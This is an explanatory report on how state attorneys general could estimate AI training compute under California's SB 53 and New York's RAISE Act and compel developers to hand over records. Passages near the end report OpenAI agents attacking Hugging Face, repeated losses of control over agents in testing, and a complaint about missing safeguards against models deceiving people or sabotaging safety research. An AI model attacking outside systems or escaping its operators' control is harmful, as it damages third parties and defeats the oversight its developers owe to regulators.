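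A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 40 trillion tokens therefore takes:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

This is just below the threshold. Reinforcement learning worth another 10 percent would bring the total to 1.06 × 10^26, just above it.

*D* counts every token the model processes, including repeats. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model goes through a data set of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so *D* is about 10 trillion. An investigator who used the size of the data set instead would underestimate the total by a factor of 164.

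The right value for *P* depends on the model's design. A dense model uses every parameter on every token, and the European Commission offers the formula only for some large models of this kind. Many large models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the model's parts. For these, an investigator should count only the active parameters, meaning those used on a given token. If the model above had 2 trillion parameters in total and 400 billion active ones, using the total would give 4.8 × 10^26 operations, five times the correct figure.

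The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the same passage. In a dense model, this work increases the formula's total by a fraction roughly equal to the passage length divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent a token). With a width of 12,000, passages of 8,000 tokens add about 6 percent and passages of 128,000 tokens add almost 90 percent. Developers usually save very long passages for a short final stage, so the effect on the total is normally modest. The European Commission's footnote on this point is too loose because it compares the passage length with the number of parameters, and any model with a billion parameters will pass that test.

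### What counts as one operation?

Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction. A developer that counted each such instruction as one operation would report 4.8 × 10^25 for the 400-billion-parameter model instead of 9.6 × 10^25. Neither statute defines an operation, but the usual practice is to count two, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did, and the developer would have trouble justifying a count of one.

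The state laws probably count low-precision operations the same as any others, because the laws cover "integer or floating-point operations" and do not mention precision. Low-precision operations use shorter, less exact numbers, which lets chips perform more of them per second. A developer might argue that an 8-bit operation is worth only half of a 16-bit one, but the European Commission rejects this and counts all operations equally. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, similarly defines compute as the total number of operations of any type.

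Repeated calculations are harder to deal with. The chips need intermediate results from the first pass when they work backwards through the model. Storing all of these takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard some and recalculate them. If the chips repeat the entire first pass, they perform 8 operations per parameter and token instead of 6. The model above would then take 1.28 × 10^26 operations, well over the threshold.

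The plain words of the statute favor counting recomputation, since the chips performed those operations during training. Casper and colleagues would count them for that reason, along with multiplications by zero. The developer can cite the European Commission, which excludes recomputation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which counted the steps of training "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". It can also argue that two identical models should not fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one company had less memory. A court could rule for either side, so an attorney general whose case depended entirely on recomputation would take a considerable risk.

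### Why reinforcement learning weakens the formula

The formula works best for the first stage of training, when a model trains on a known quantity of text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own text, often dozens of attempts at the same problem, which software or another model then scores. The number of tokens depends on the number of problems, the number of attempts at each problem and the length of each attempt. Developers seldom include these tokens when they report the size of their training data.

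Each token in an attempt takes 2 operations per parameter to generate and 6 more if the developer trains on it. For the 400-billion-parameter model, generating and training on about 3 trillion tokens would add 10 percent to the total. With 1.5 trillion tokens, whether the total crosses the threshold depends on whether the operations used to generate them count. Adding only the operations for training on them brings the total to 9.96 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. Adding the operations for generating them as well brings it to 1.008 × 10^26, which is above it.

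The state should win that dispute, because the statute includes computing for reinforcement learning, and without the attempts there would be nothing to learn from. The same argument applies to attempts the developer scored and then dropped, but it is weaker for the separate model that scores them. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train such a model, but the state laws' broader wording might cover both training and running it.

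Older estimates could safely ignore most compute used after the first stage of training. In 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* treated fine-tuning compute as small compared with first-stage compute, though it noted an exception, Swift, a small robotics model that used about twice as much compute for fine-tuning as for the first stage. Large developers have since used much more compute for reinforcement learning, so an estimate that covers only the first stage is now better treated as a minimum.

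### Estimating compute from the chips

The other method starts from the hardware:

*C = N × L × H × U*

*N* is the number of chips, *L* is the number of seconds they ran, *H* is the maximum number of operations each can perform per second, and *U* is utilization, the share of that maximum the run achieved. Utilization is always below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data, exchanging results and recovering from faults. If the number of chips changes during the run, the European Commission advises calculating each period separately and adding the results.

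An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilization, it completes about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or about 146 days on 20,000 chips.

This method needs no information about the model's design, and it covers reinforcement learning if the hours include it. Its weak point is that the total depends on utilization. The same 70 million hours would produce 7.5 × 10^25 operations at 30 percent utilization and 1.25 × 10^26 at 50 percent. The European Commission assumes 50 percent in one of its own examples, a model that took 370,000 hours on H100s. A developer can usually calculate the real figure from its training logs, but an outsider normally has to assume one. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that H100s already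 contain counters that track operations.

An investigator who takes the wrong maximum chip rate from a product sheet could also put a developer over the threshold by mistake. The H100's rate roughly doubles for 8-bit numbers, so the investigator has to find out which precision the developer used, and for how much of the run. Nvidia also advertises rates about twice as high again for calculations in which half the weights are zero, but large training runs rarely meet that condition.

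Even published examples need checking. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries, says a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization to reach 10^26 operations. At the H100's 16-bit rate, those inputs give about 1.6 × 10^26. If an expert relied on the paper's figures as the minimum for crossing the threshold, the developer's lawyer could expose the error in court by redoing the multiplication.

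### Why the two methods disagree

Suppose an investigator calculates 9.6 × 10^25 operations from a model's size and training data, then finds that the developer used 85 million H100 chip-hours. At 40 percent utilization, those hours come to 1.21 × 10^26 operations. Both figures could be correct, because the formula accounts for only about 67 million of the hours. The other 18 million may have gone to reinforcement learning, restarts, tests or a different model. If about 3 million of those count, the total passes the threshold. Cloud records may help show what the chips were doing.

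The gap can also come from the definition of utilization. Some engineers count only the operations that the formula predicts, while others include recomputation. The same run might therefore have a utilization of 40 percent under the first definition and 50 percent under the second. A total calculated from the first figure will roughly match the formula's, while the second gives the number of operations the chips performed. An expert who takes a percentage from a log without checking its definition will include or exclude recomputation without considering whether the law counts it.

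Agreement between the methods is good evidence only if their inputs are independent. If the developer's engineers calculated utilization from the parameter count, an error in that count will affect both estimates.

### How large is the error?

The European Commission lets developers choose how to estimate compute, provided they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. It allows this margin partly because developers may have to estimate before training ends. They must also document their assumptions and uncertainties, so a company that sells its models in Europe may already have a written calculation. An investigator would have to adjust it for the differences between the EU and state counting rules.

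If a developer reports an estimate of 9 × 10^25 operations that is accurate to within 30 percent, the true total could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26, so it could fall on either side of the 10^26 threshold. Only an estimate below about 7.7 × 10^25 rules out a crossing, and only one above about 1.43 × 10^26 establishes it for certain. The state laws contain no margin of error, but a civil case doesn't require certainty, so an estimate between those two figures could still be enough to prove a crossing if the evidence behind it is good.

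Outsiders' estimates will often be off by more than 30 percent because errors multiply. If an expert knows both the active parameters and the training tokens to within 20 percent and estimates 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the true total could be anywhere from about 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^26. The extremes are less likely than the middle if the two errors are independent, but they become more likely if both figures come from the same unreliable source.

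Pistillo and Villalobos report wide ranges for how much compute some techniques save. For example, enlarging an existing model instead of training a new one saves between 20 and 76 percent. They caution that such estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure savings. The state cannot add the saved compute to the total, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act count the operations that took place, even if a less efficient developer would have needed twice as many to build the same model.

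## What can be learned from public evidence?

An attorney general can read technical papers, prospectuses and building permits without using any legal powers. These sources sometimes contain the inputs for one of the two methods of estimating training compute. The developers of the best-known models publish few of these figures, so outsiders also try to infer them from spending, data centres and the finished model's behaviour.

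### What developers publish

The most useful public document is a technical paper that gives both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, because anyone can use them to estimate the training compute. Meta published both for its open model Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, used them to calculate that training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Model cards for closed models usually leave out both numbers.

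Executives' statements can supply some of the missing information. Epoch estimated that training xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, based on the training time, the available hardware, and statements from xAI and its founder, Elon Musk. Remarks about cost are less helpful. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and from this Epoch could only narrow its estimate to between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations.

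In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than the threshold of 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

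Anthropic could still fall under either law, because the word "most" allows exceptions and a single model above the threshold is enough. An investigator would also want to know how McCandlish counted models that build on earlier ones. If a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on one version and continues training it with another 4 × 10^25, the second version's total under both statutes is 1.1 × 10^26, but an engineer asked about the second run might truthfully answer 4 × 10^25.

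### Epoch AI's count and its grades

Epoch AI's list of the largest models, last updated around mid-2025, includes 33 that Epoch believes took at least 10^25 operations to train. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have central estimates above 10^26, with Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. In a later summary, Epoch puts the largest known training run, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. We found no newer Epoch count of models above 10^26.

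The true number in mid-2025 may have been higher than two, since Epoch gave no figure for eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 45 and 148 released models would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. It extrapolates from earlier growth in compute, and McCandlish's statement is a reason to think the forecast may be too high.

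To find candidates, Epoch's researchers look through new releases from leading developers, the top of benchmark rankings and the most downloaded open models. They calculate compute directly when developers disclose enough information, and otherwise estimate it from performance. They labelled nine of the 33 estimates "high-precision", and none of those nine were for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

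Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines the three grades in Epoch's wider database by how far the true value may lie above or below the estimate. The grades represent 90 percent confidence intervals, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The last column of the table follows from the first two.

| Grade | True value lies within a factor of | Lowest estimate whose whole range is above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
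| Confident | 3 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | 10 | 10^27 |
| Speculative | 30 | 3 × 10^27 |

A civil case doesn't require the whole range to be above the threshold, but a developer's lawyer would point to the bottom of it. Grok-3's whole range would be above the threshold if its estimate is accurate to within a factor of three. Claude Opus 4's would not, because Epoch thought training that model had probably taken between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations. Epoch started from an estimate for an older, smaller Claude model and assumed that Anthropic had scaled up.

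Even a company's own statement can produce an implausible estimate when it refers to someone else's model. The start-up Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40 percent as much compute as GPT-4. Based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 operations, less than the 10^25 that Inflection had reported for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch decided that the newer model must have used at least as much as the older one and recorded 10^25. That correction is sensible for a database, but a state that used it in court would have to defend it against Inflection's 40 percent statement.

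The list also has two gaps that matter under the state laws. Epoch counts publicly disclosed models, but the laws also cover models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic's recently published charts include three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, 机器之心 reported. Epoch also does not count later versions of a large model separately, so its list could miss a model that crossed the threshold only through further training.

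### Why benchmark scores are weak evidence of compute

Epoch estimates a new model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that would correspond to the new model's score. The estimate is the median across all available benchmarks.

Epoch tested how accurately a model's compute can be estimated from its scores by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90 percent interval for the error ran from 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The same error would make a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations appear well above the threshold.

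The curve is reliable only if a new model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the models used to draw it. If developers have since found better training methods or data, the new model needs less compute for the same score, and the estimate comes out too high. For this reason, Epoch did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Most leading models are now reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch also avoids the method for these models, because their scores depend partly on how much compute they use for each answer.

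A poor score doesn't prove that a model is below the threshold either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' more efficient methods. This case and McCandlish's statement that some Claude models advanced the frontier on less than 10^26 operations make it hard to infer much about a model's compute from its leaderboard rank.

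Developers have begun to publish pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), after OpenAI had released its own. More compute reduces loss, but so do better data and better model design. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, which counts toward the legal total. An investigator could use a sudden drop in loss to choose which model to ask about, but could not calculate that model's compute from the published record.

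### Speed and price as clues to size

A customer using a model through its API, the interface through which other software sends it requests, can measure how fast the model writes and knows the price per token. Speed and price are both clues to the model's size. The chips have to read the active parameters from memory to write each token, so a larger model is normally slower and more expensive to run.

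However, many other things affect speed and price. A company can serve more customers at once on each chip, which lowers the cost per token but slows each answer. It can buy faster chips, sell at a loss to win customers, or charge a high margin because it has no close competitor. Comparisons with older products are also unreliable because the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Even a correct estimate of the model's size supplies only one of the formula's two inputs, because the price does not reveal how many tokens the developer trained on.

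Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind on LessWrong, had guessed that the first training of Anthropic's Opus 4.x models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After McCandlish's statement, Nesov revised the assumptions in a comment in backslashN's thread:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
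| Hardware efficiency when serving customers | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Training compute these imply | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

If Anthropic's chips run less efficiently than Nesov had assumed, each token costs more to produce, so the same price and profit margin imply a smaller model. Training a smaller model on fewer tokens per parameter takes about a quarter of the compute. These changed assumptions moved the estimate from three times the threshold to below it, although the product's price had not changed. Nesov still thought Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models could be above 10^26.

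### Contracts, spending and data centres

Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose important contracts, and a supplier's disclosure can reveal what a private customer spends. SpaceX disclosed in its May 2026 prospectus that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for computing at its Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres, under an agreement that runs to May 2029. At an illustrative price of $2 per H100 chip-hour, that would buy 625 million chip-hours a month, about nine times the 70 million that a run of 10^26 operations needs.

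At the same price, those 70 million chip-hours would cost about $140 million. Newer chips or a good discount could reduce this considerably, but a company that has spent only a few million dollars on computing in total is very unlikely to have crossed the threshold. An attorney general can therefore use spending to help rule companies out.

Public evidence of total spending is much less useful for proving that a large developer crossed the threshold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A $140 million training run would be 1.4 percent of that, and the rest could have gone to serving customers, running experiments or training several smaller models. The total can be misleading, since most of the models Anthropic released that year were below the threshold, according to McCandlish's statement.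 Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides compute between activities, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but that would not give the total for any one model.

Data centres are hard to hide. Satellite images show when a building went up and how much cooling equipment it has, and permits may give the capacity of its generators or electrical connection. An analyst can use this evidence to estimate the power supply and then the number of chips it could support. Epoch estimates that the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and computing capacity equal to roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, the whole site could perform 10^26 operations in just over four days.

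At the same ratio of chips to power, a 30-megawatt data centre would hold the equivalent of about 19,000 H100s and would need five months. A company that had only that building and released its model six weeks after the power came on could not have done all the training there, but it might have rented chips elsewhere. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch's estimate, so many developers train in buildings that belong to someone else. An image cannot show which customer was using the chips, or whether the chips were training a model or answering questions, but the owner's private records might.

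Epoch also estimates how much compute individual developers use, but only for five of the largest: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. A company that plausibly considers itself below the threshold is more likely to be smaller or less familiar, and there is less public information about such companies.

### The Midas Project's complaint

Outside groups can review some of this public evidence for the state. In February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. The complaint concerned OpenAI's duty to follow its own safety framework, not compute.

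OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the model was the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests had found no such ability, but accepted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

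The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation, so an outside group may never learn whether its complaint had any effect.

The Midas Project could make its case using only public material because OpenAI had published a framework, as SB 53 required, and had described the model's risks in a public safety report. A group that suspected a company of crossing the compute threshold would have no such pair of documents to compare. It could submit a compute estimate and its reasons for doubting the company's classification, but the company might never have published a figure to check against that estimate.

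### From public evidence to an inquiry

State attorneys general have already acted on public information about AI developers. In August 2026, several of them wrote to OpenAI about its agents' hack of the AI company Hugging Face. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), they relied partly on press reports and wrote that OpenAI may have broken the law "based on facts already in the public record". Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reported that California Attorney General Rob Bonta also announced an investigation. But that hack had an identifiable victim, and OpenAI had disclosed it. When a developer crosses a compute threshold unnoticed, there is no incident for anyone to report. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

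Public evidence could give an attorney general a reasonable basis for an inquiry. Suppose a company with $3 billion in revenue has published no framework, has a disclosed contract for $400 million of computing, and released a large general-purpose model five months after the contract began. These facts do not prove that the company crossed the threshold, but they justify asking how it calculated its total. The state could also question the supplier named in the contract and focus on the months before the model's release, since the original training must have ended by then.

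If the model's true total were several times the threshold, public evidence might come close to proving the case, as it might for Grok-3. It would rarely be enough if the total were near the threshold. Totals of 9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 differ by about a fifth, but even the estimates Epoch is most confident in could be off by a factor of three. The state would need the developer's own records to tell such totals apart.

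## What can a developer be compelled to hand over?

Before filing a lawsuit, an attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena requiring a developer to produce documents, answer written questions or send a witness. The attorneys general of California and New York have this power under general laws much older than SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

### Where the power comes from

Section 11180 of the California Government Code lets the head of every state department investigate violations of law and subjects within the department's jurisdiction. Under section 11181, the department head can inspect and copy records, subpoena documents and witnesses, and send interrogatories, which are written questions that the recipient has to answer.

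The Attorney General heads California's Department of Justice. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County*, a 1961 antitrust case, the California Supreme Court confirmed that the Attorney General could use these powers in an area where the office had enforcement authority, even with no hearing pending. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, so a developer would have trouble arguing that compliance with SB 53 is outside the office's jurisdiction.

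Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law allows the Attorney General to issue subpoenas and to sue over repeated fraud or illegality. Until the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the Attorney General can't treat a missing framework as illegal, but could already investigate a false public statement about compute as possible fraud. After that date, the Attorney General could also subpoena information about earlier training runs, since the Act also covers the developers that conducted them.

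A developer that ignores one of these subpoenas has not yet disobeyed a court. In California, the Attorney General would have to petition the superior court under section 11187 for an order, and the company would risk contempt only if it disobeyed that order. In New York, a developer can ask a court to quash the subpoena or wait for the Attorney General to ask a court to enforce it. When a witness failed to appear in 2014, the Attorney General asked a New York court for $50 in costs, a $50 penalty and the court reporter's fees. These sums are trivial for a large developer, so the state has to rely on the court order for leverage.

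### How much suspicion does the state need?

A state can demand a developer's records without first showing that the developer probably crossed the threshold. California's standard is especially low. Its courts follow *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), in which the US Supreme Court compared an investigating agency to a grand jury. A grand jury can act on suspicion, or just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. The agency must still have authority over the subject, and its demand must be reasonably clear and relevant.

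In New York, the Attorney General must show "some factual basis" for a subpoena, as the state's Court of Appeals confirmed in *Napatco, Inc. v. Lefkowitz* (1978). The office has to do so only after the recipient moves to quash, according to a later New York court ruling. In *Matter of Schneiderman v Rillen*, a sworn statement from one of the Attorney General's own lawyers was enough. The recipient then has the burden of showing that the Attorney General lacks authority or that the subpoena lacks relevance or a factual basis. New York courts quash a subpoena only if it is obviously futile or the information is "utterly irrelevant to any proper inquiry".

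Public evidence should often meet this standard. A lawyer's statement that a high-revenue company has a large computing contract and no published framework would probably be enough, even without an expert's estimate of the model's training compute.

### Can a developer refuse because the law does not cover it?

A developer that considers itself below the threshold may argue that the state has no authority to investigate it. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Endicott Johnson v. Perkins* (1943). A shoe manufacturer had refused to hand over payroll records for some of its plants, arguing that a federal labor law did not cover them. The Court held that the Secretary of Labor could get the records before deciding whether the law covered those plants.

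That case concerned a federal agency, but its reasoning fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act well. Whether either law covers a developer depends largely on how much compute it used, and the evidence for that is in the developer's own records. If the state had to prove the figure before it could see those records, it could investigate only developers it could already show had crossed the threshold.

The developer has a better objection if it can show, without using its training records, that the law doesn't cover it. If its audited accounts show revenue of $80 million and it has no affiliates, it can't owe the civil penalty in either state. A company that only sells access to another developer's model could produce the license. California could still investigate either company under the Unfair Competition Law, but a judge might expect a better explanation of why the state needs the training logs.

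A company whose largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train may prefer to show the state its calculation. This would probably cost less than litigation, and the state would have little reason to pursue the matter if the supporting records matched the calculation.

### Which records should the state ask for?

No single record is likely to contain the total compute that counts toward the legal threshold, because engineers keep records to run and repair their systems, and different teams may handle the first stage of training, reinforcement learning and the budget. An investigator would want several kinds of record to check against one another.

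| Record | What it helps to prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs, from the software that assigns chips to tasks | Chip-hours for each run, and the date of crossing | Job names may not identify the model |
| Training configurations, the settings for a run | Active parameters, number precision, and whether the chips repeated calculations to save memory | Engineers may change settings during the run |
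| Token counts | The amount of text processed, including repeats | May leave out reinforcement learning |
| Checkpoint records, listing saved copies of the weights | Which earlier model each version started from, and when | The developer may delete old copies |
| Run-tracking data, such as charts of speed and error | Utilization, restarts and abandoned branches | Teams may define utilization differently |
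| Compute budgets | How much compute the developer intended to use | Plans change |
| Board papers | Who approved the run, and how large they expected it to be | Often rounded or optimistic |
| Compute estimates prepared for EU regulators | The developer's own total and its assumptions | EU counting rules differ |

Suppose the scheduler logs show that a developer ran 20,000 H100s for 150 days, or 72 million chip-hours. The run-tracking data show 38 percent utilization at 16-bit precision, which gives 9.8 × 10^25 operations. The configuration lists 400 billion active parameters and 16 million tokens per training step, and the last checkpoint is from step 2.5 million. The model therefore processed 40 trillion tokens, and the formula based on parameters and tokens gives 9.6 × 10^25 operations. The two estimates agree, and both are just under the threshold.

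The checkpoint records then show that the company released a later model, which another team made by training the last checkpoint further with reinforcement learning under a different project name. The scheduler lists 6 million more chip-hours for that project. At 25 percent utilization, they add 5.3 × 10^24 operations, bringing the total to between 1.01 × 10^26 and 1.03 × 10^26. An investigator who had asked only for records of "the training run" would have missed the crossing.

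The demand should therefore cover every stage of training for each model, including models the company has used only internally. The state should also ask which earlier model each one started from and whether an affiliate did any of the work. If it suspects that a run in progress will cross the threshold, it should ask for the budget and the approved training plan, since logs record only the computing done so far.

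Written questions are useful because logs are rarely clear without explanation. The state could ask the developer for each model's total compute, which stages that total includes, and how it defined utilization. If the developer left out reinforcement learning, its answer should make that clear, and the state would then have a narrower dispute about which compute counts.

The format of the records matters too. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), sent to OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack, requires the company to produce documents as images of letter-size pages. That works for emails, but a scheduler log with millions of rows would be almost useless in that form. An investigator seeking compute records should ask for the database itself, with a key to its column names.

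The state rarely needs the model's weights. They can reveal the number of parameters, but so can the configuration, and anyone who stole the weights from a government office could run the model. A list of checkpoints with their dates, sizes and step numbers would normally be enough.

### The OpenAI investigation

No state is known to have demanded training records to test whether a developer crossed the compute threshold. The best evidence of how a frontier developer might respond to such a demand comes from the 2026 investigations of OpenAI, which concerned the company's conduct.

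States had begun to investigate OpenAI before the July hack. On 12 June, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, served it with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). California and New York could also cooperate in a compute case, so that the developer would not have to produce the same logs twice.

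After the hack, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August. The signers listed in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* do not include California or New York. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant records, protect employees who reported unlawful conduct, and stop certain tests until it could run them safely. They also warned that failing to keep records could lead to court sanctions, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. A preservation letter takes a state very little effort, and in a compute case the state should send one early, before engineers delete old checkpoints to free storage.

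Alabama, one of the 15, issued its subpoena on 20 August and gave OpenAI until 14 September to respond. Its 16 requests cover the hack, OpenAI's safety measures, similar incidents and employees who raised concerns. None mentions training compute, although the request for "all materials" about an unreleased model is broad enough to include that model's training records. The instructions would be more useful in a compute case than the requests, because they require OpenAI to say who destroyed any missing document, when and why, and require the person who compiles the response to sign an affidavit.

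California announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and served its own subpoena on 30 September. The attorney general's office said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California laws (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier under an agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' summary of Politico's reporting (*California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). A state would have no such agreement with most developers.

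Bonta sued on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena. The case is in San Francisco Superior Court (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). The state alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. It wants court orders to end the alleged practices and public nuisance, as well as restitution, any profits from the violations, and civil penalties.

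Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If that is right, investigators obtained a number about three times the public one, even though the state says OpenAI obstructed them. Similarly, a company that has never published its total training compute may still have to give it to an investigator.

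The investigation also shows how little a state may get at first. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI gave thin, redacted answers to the subpoenas and refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on these allegations. Large companies often produce documents in batches over several months, so OpenAI may argue that 47 days was too short for a full response. In a compute case, redactions could hide the parameter and token counts and leave the rest of the document almost useless.

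The complaint does not cite SB 53 in its caption. Its introduction alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. In the introduction, the state uses this allegation to argue that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

The size of the penalty depends on which law the state uses. Under the Unfair Competition Law, California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, instead of counting every misled user, the penalties would total $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

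Suing gave the state another way to get records. In discovery, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, and a judge can penalize a party that refuses. The state did not need complete records to file, because it made its allegations "based on information and belief". An attorney general with good public evidence that a developer crossed the threshold could do the same, but discovery might show that the true total was below it, at 8 × 10^25 for example.

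### Overbroad demands

A developer's most common objection is that the state has asked for too much. A New York Supreme Court (2025) ruling repeated the long-standing rule that no agency may conduct an "unlimited and general inquisition" in the hope of finding a violation, and noted that courts presume an attorney general is acting in good faith.

In 2014, Airbnb defeated a subpoena from New York's Attorney General because it was too broad. The Attorney General was investigating whether people who rented out homes through the site were breaking a law on short-term rentals and failing to pay hotel taxes. A judge in Albany accepted that the investigation had a factual basis, but quashed the subpoena because it covered hosts across the state, including many to whom those laws did not apply. The Attorney General served a narrower subpoena the next day. About a week later, Airbnb agreed to hand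 over data with the hosts' names removed.

Courts can also remove one request and enforce the rest. In *Lennon v Cuomo*, the trial judge ordered magazine subscription agents to comply with every demand except number 14, and New York's Appellate Division affirmed the order. A developer may therefore succeed in its strongest objection to one request and still have to produce its logs under another.

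Alabama's subpoena is open to this objection because it requires OpenAI to identify everyone who has raised a safety concern about any model test, with no date limit. A compute demand for "all documents relating to training" would be even more open to it, because it could cover most of a developer's engineering records. The state would be safer asking for records "sufficient to show" the inputs to the calculation, for named models and a set period. Alabama used similar wording in its request about the harm from the hack.

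A narrow demand can miss the important run, as in the reinforcement learning example above. The state could reduce this risk by first demanding a short list of all large training runs, then asking for detailed logs only for those that might count toward the threshold. The list could cover every run above 10^24 operations, 1 percent of the threshold. That would leave out thousands of small experiments, but a determined developer could split its work into runs below the cutoff. The state should therefore count runs that continue from the same checkpoint as one run.

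### Trade secrets and legal privilege

Developers treat parameter counts, training data and methods as trade secrets. xAI challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data, in a federal lawsuit filed on 29 December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that it also compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, PPC Land reported. The company said its data sets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

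As of early December 2026, no known ruling has struck down AB 2013. According to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI brought another constitutional challenge in April 2026, against Colorado's AI law. A win for xAI in California would help a developer resist a law requiring it to publish its training compute. It would help less against a subpoena, because the developer would be giving its records to investigators, not competitors.

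Section 11183 of California's Government Code makes it a crime for an officer to reveal confidential business information from subpoenaed records, with exceptions that include testimony in court. The New York Appellate Division has upheld an Attorney General's subpoena despite the recipients' concerns about their immigrant clients' confidentiality. Neither the statute nor the ruling guarantees that records will stay secret if the state later uses them in a lawsuit, so the developer would probably ask a judge to seal the most sensitive parts.

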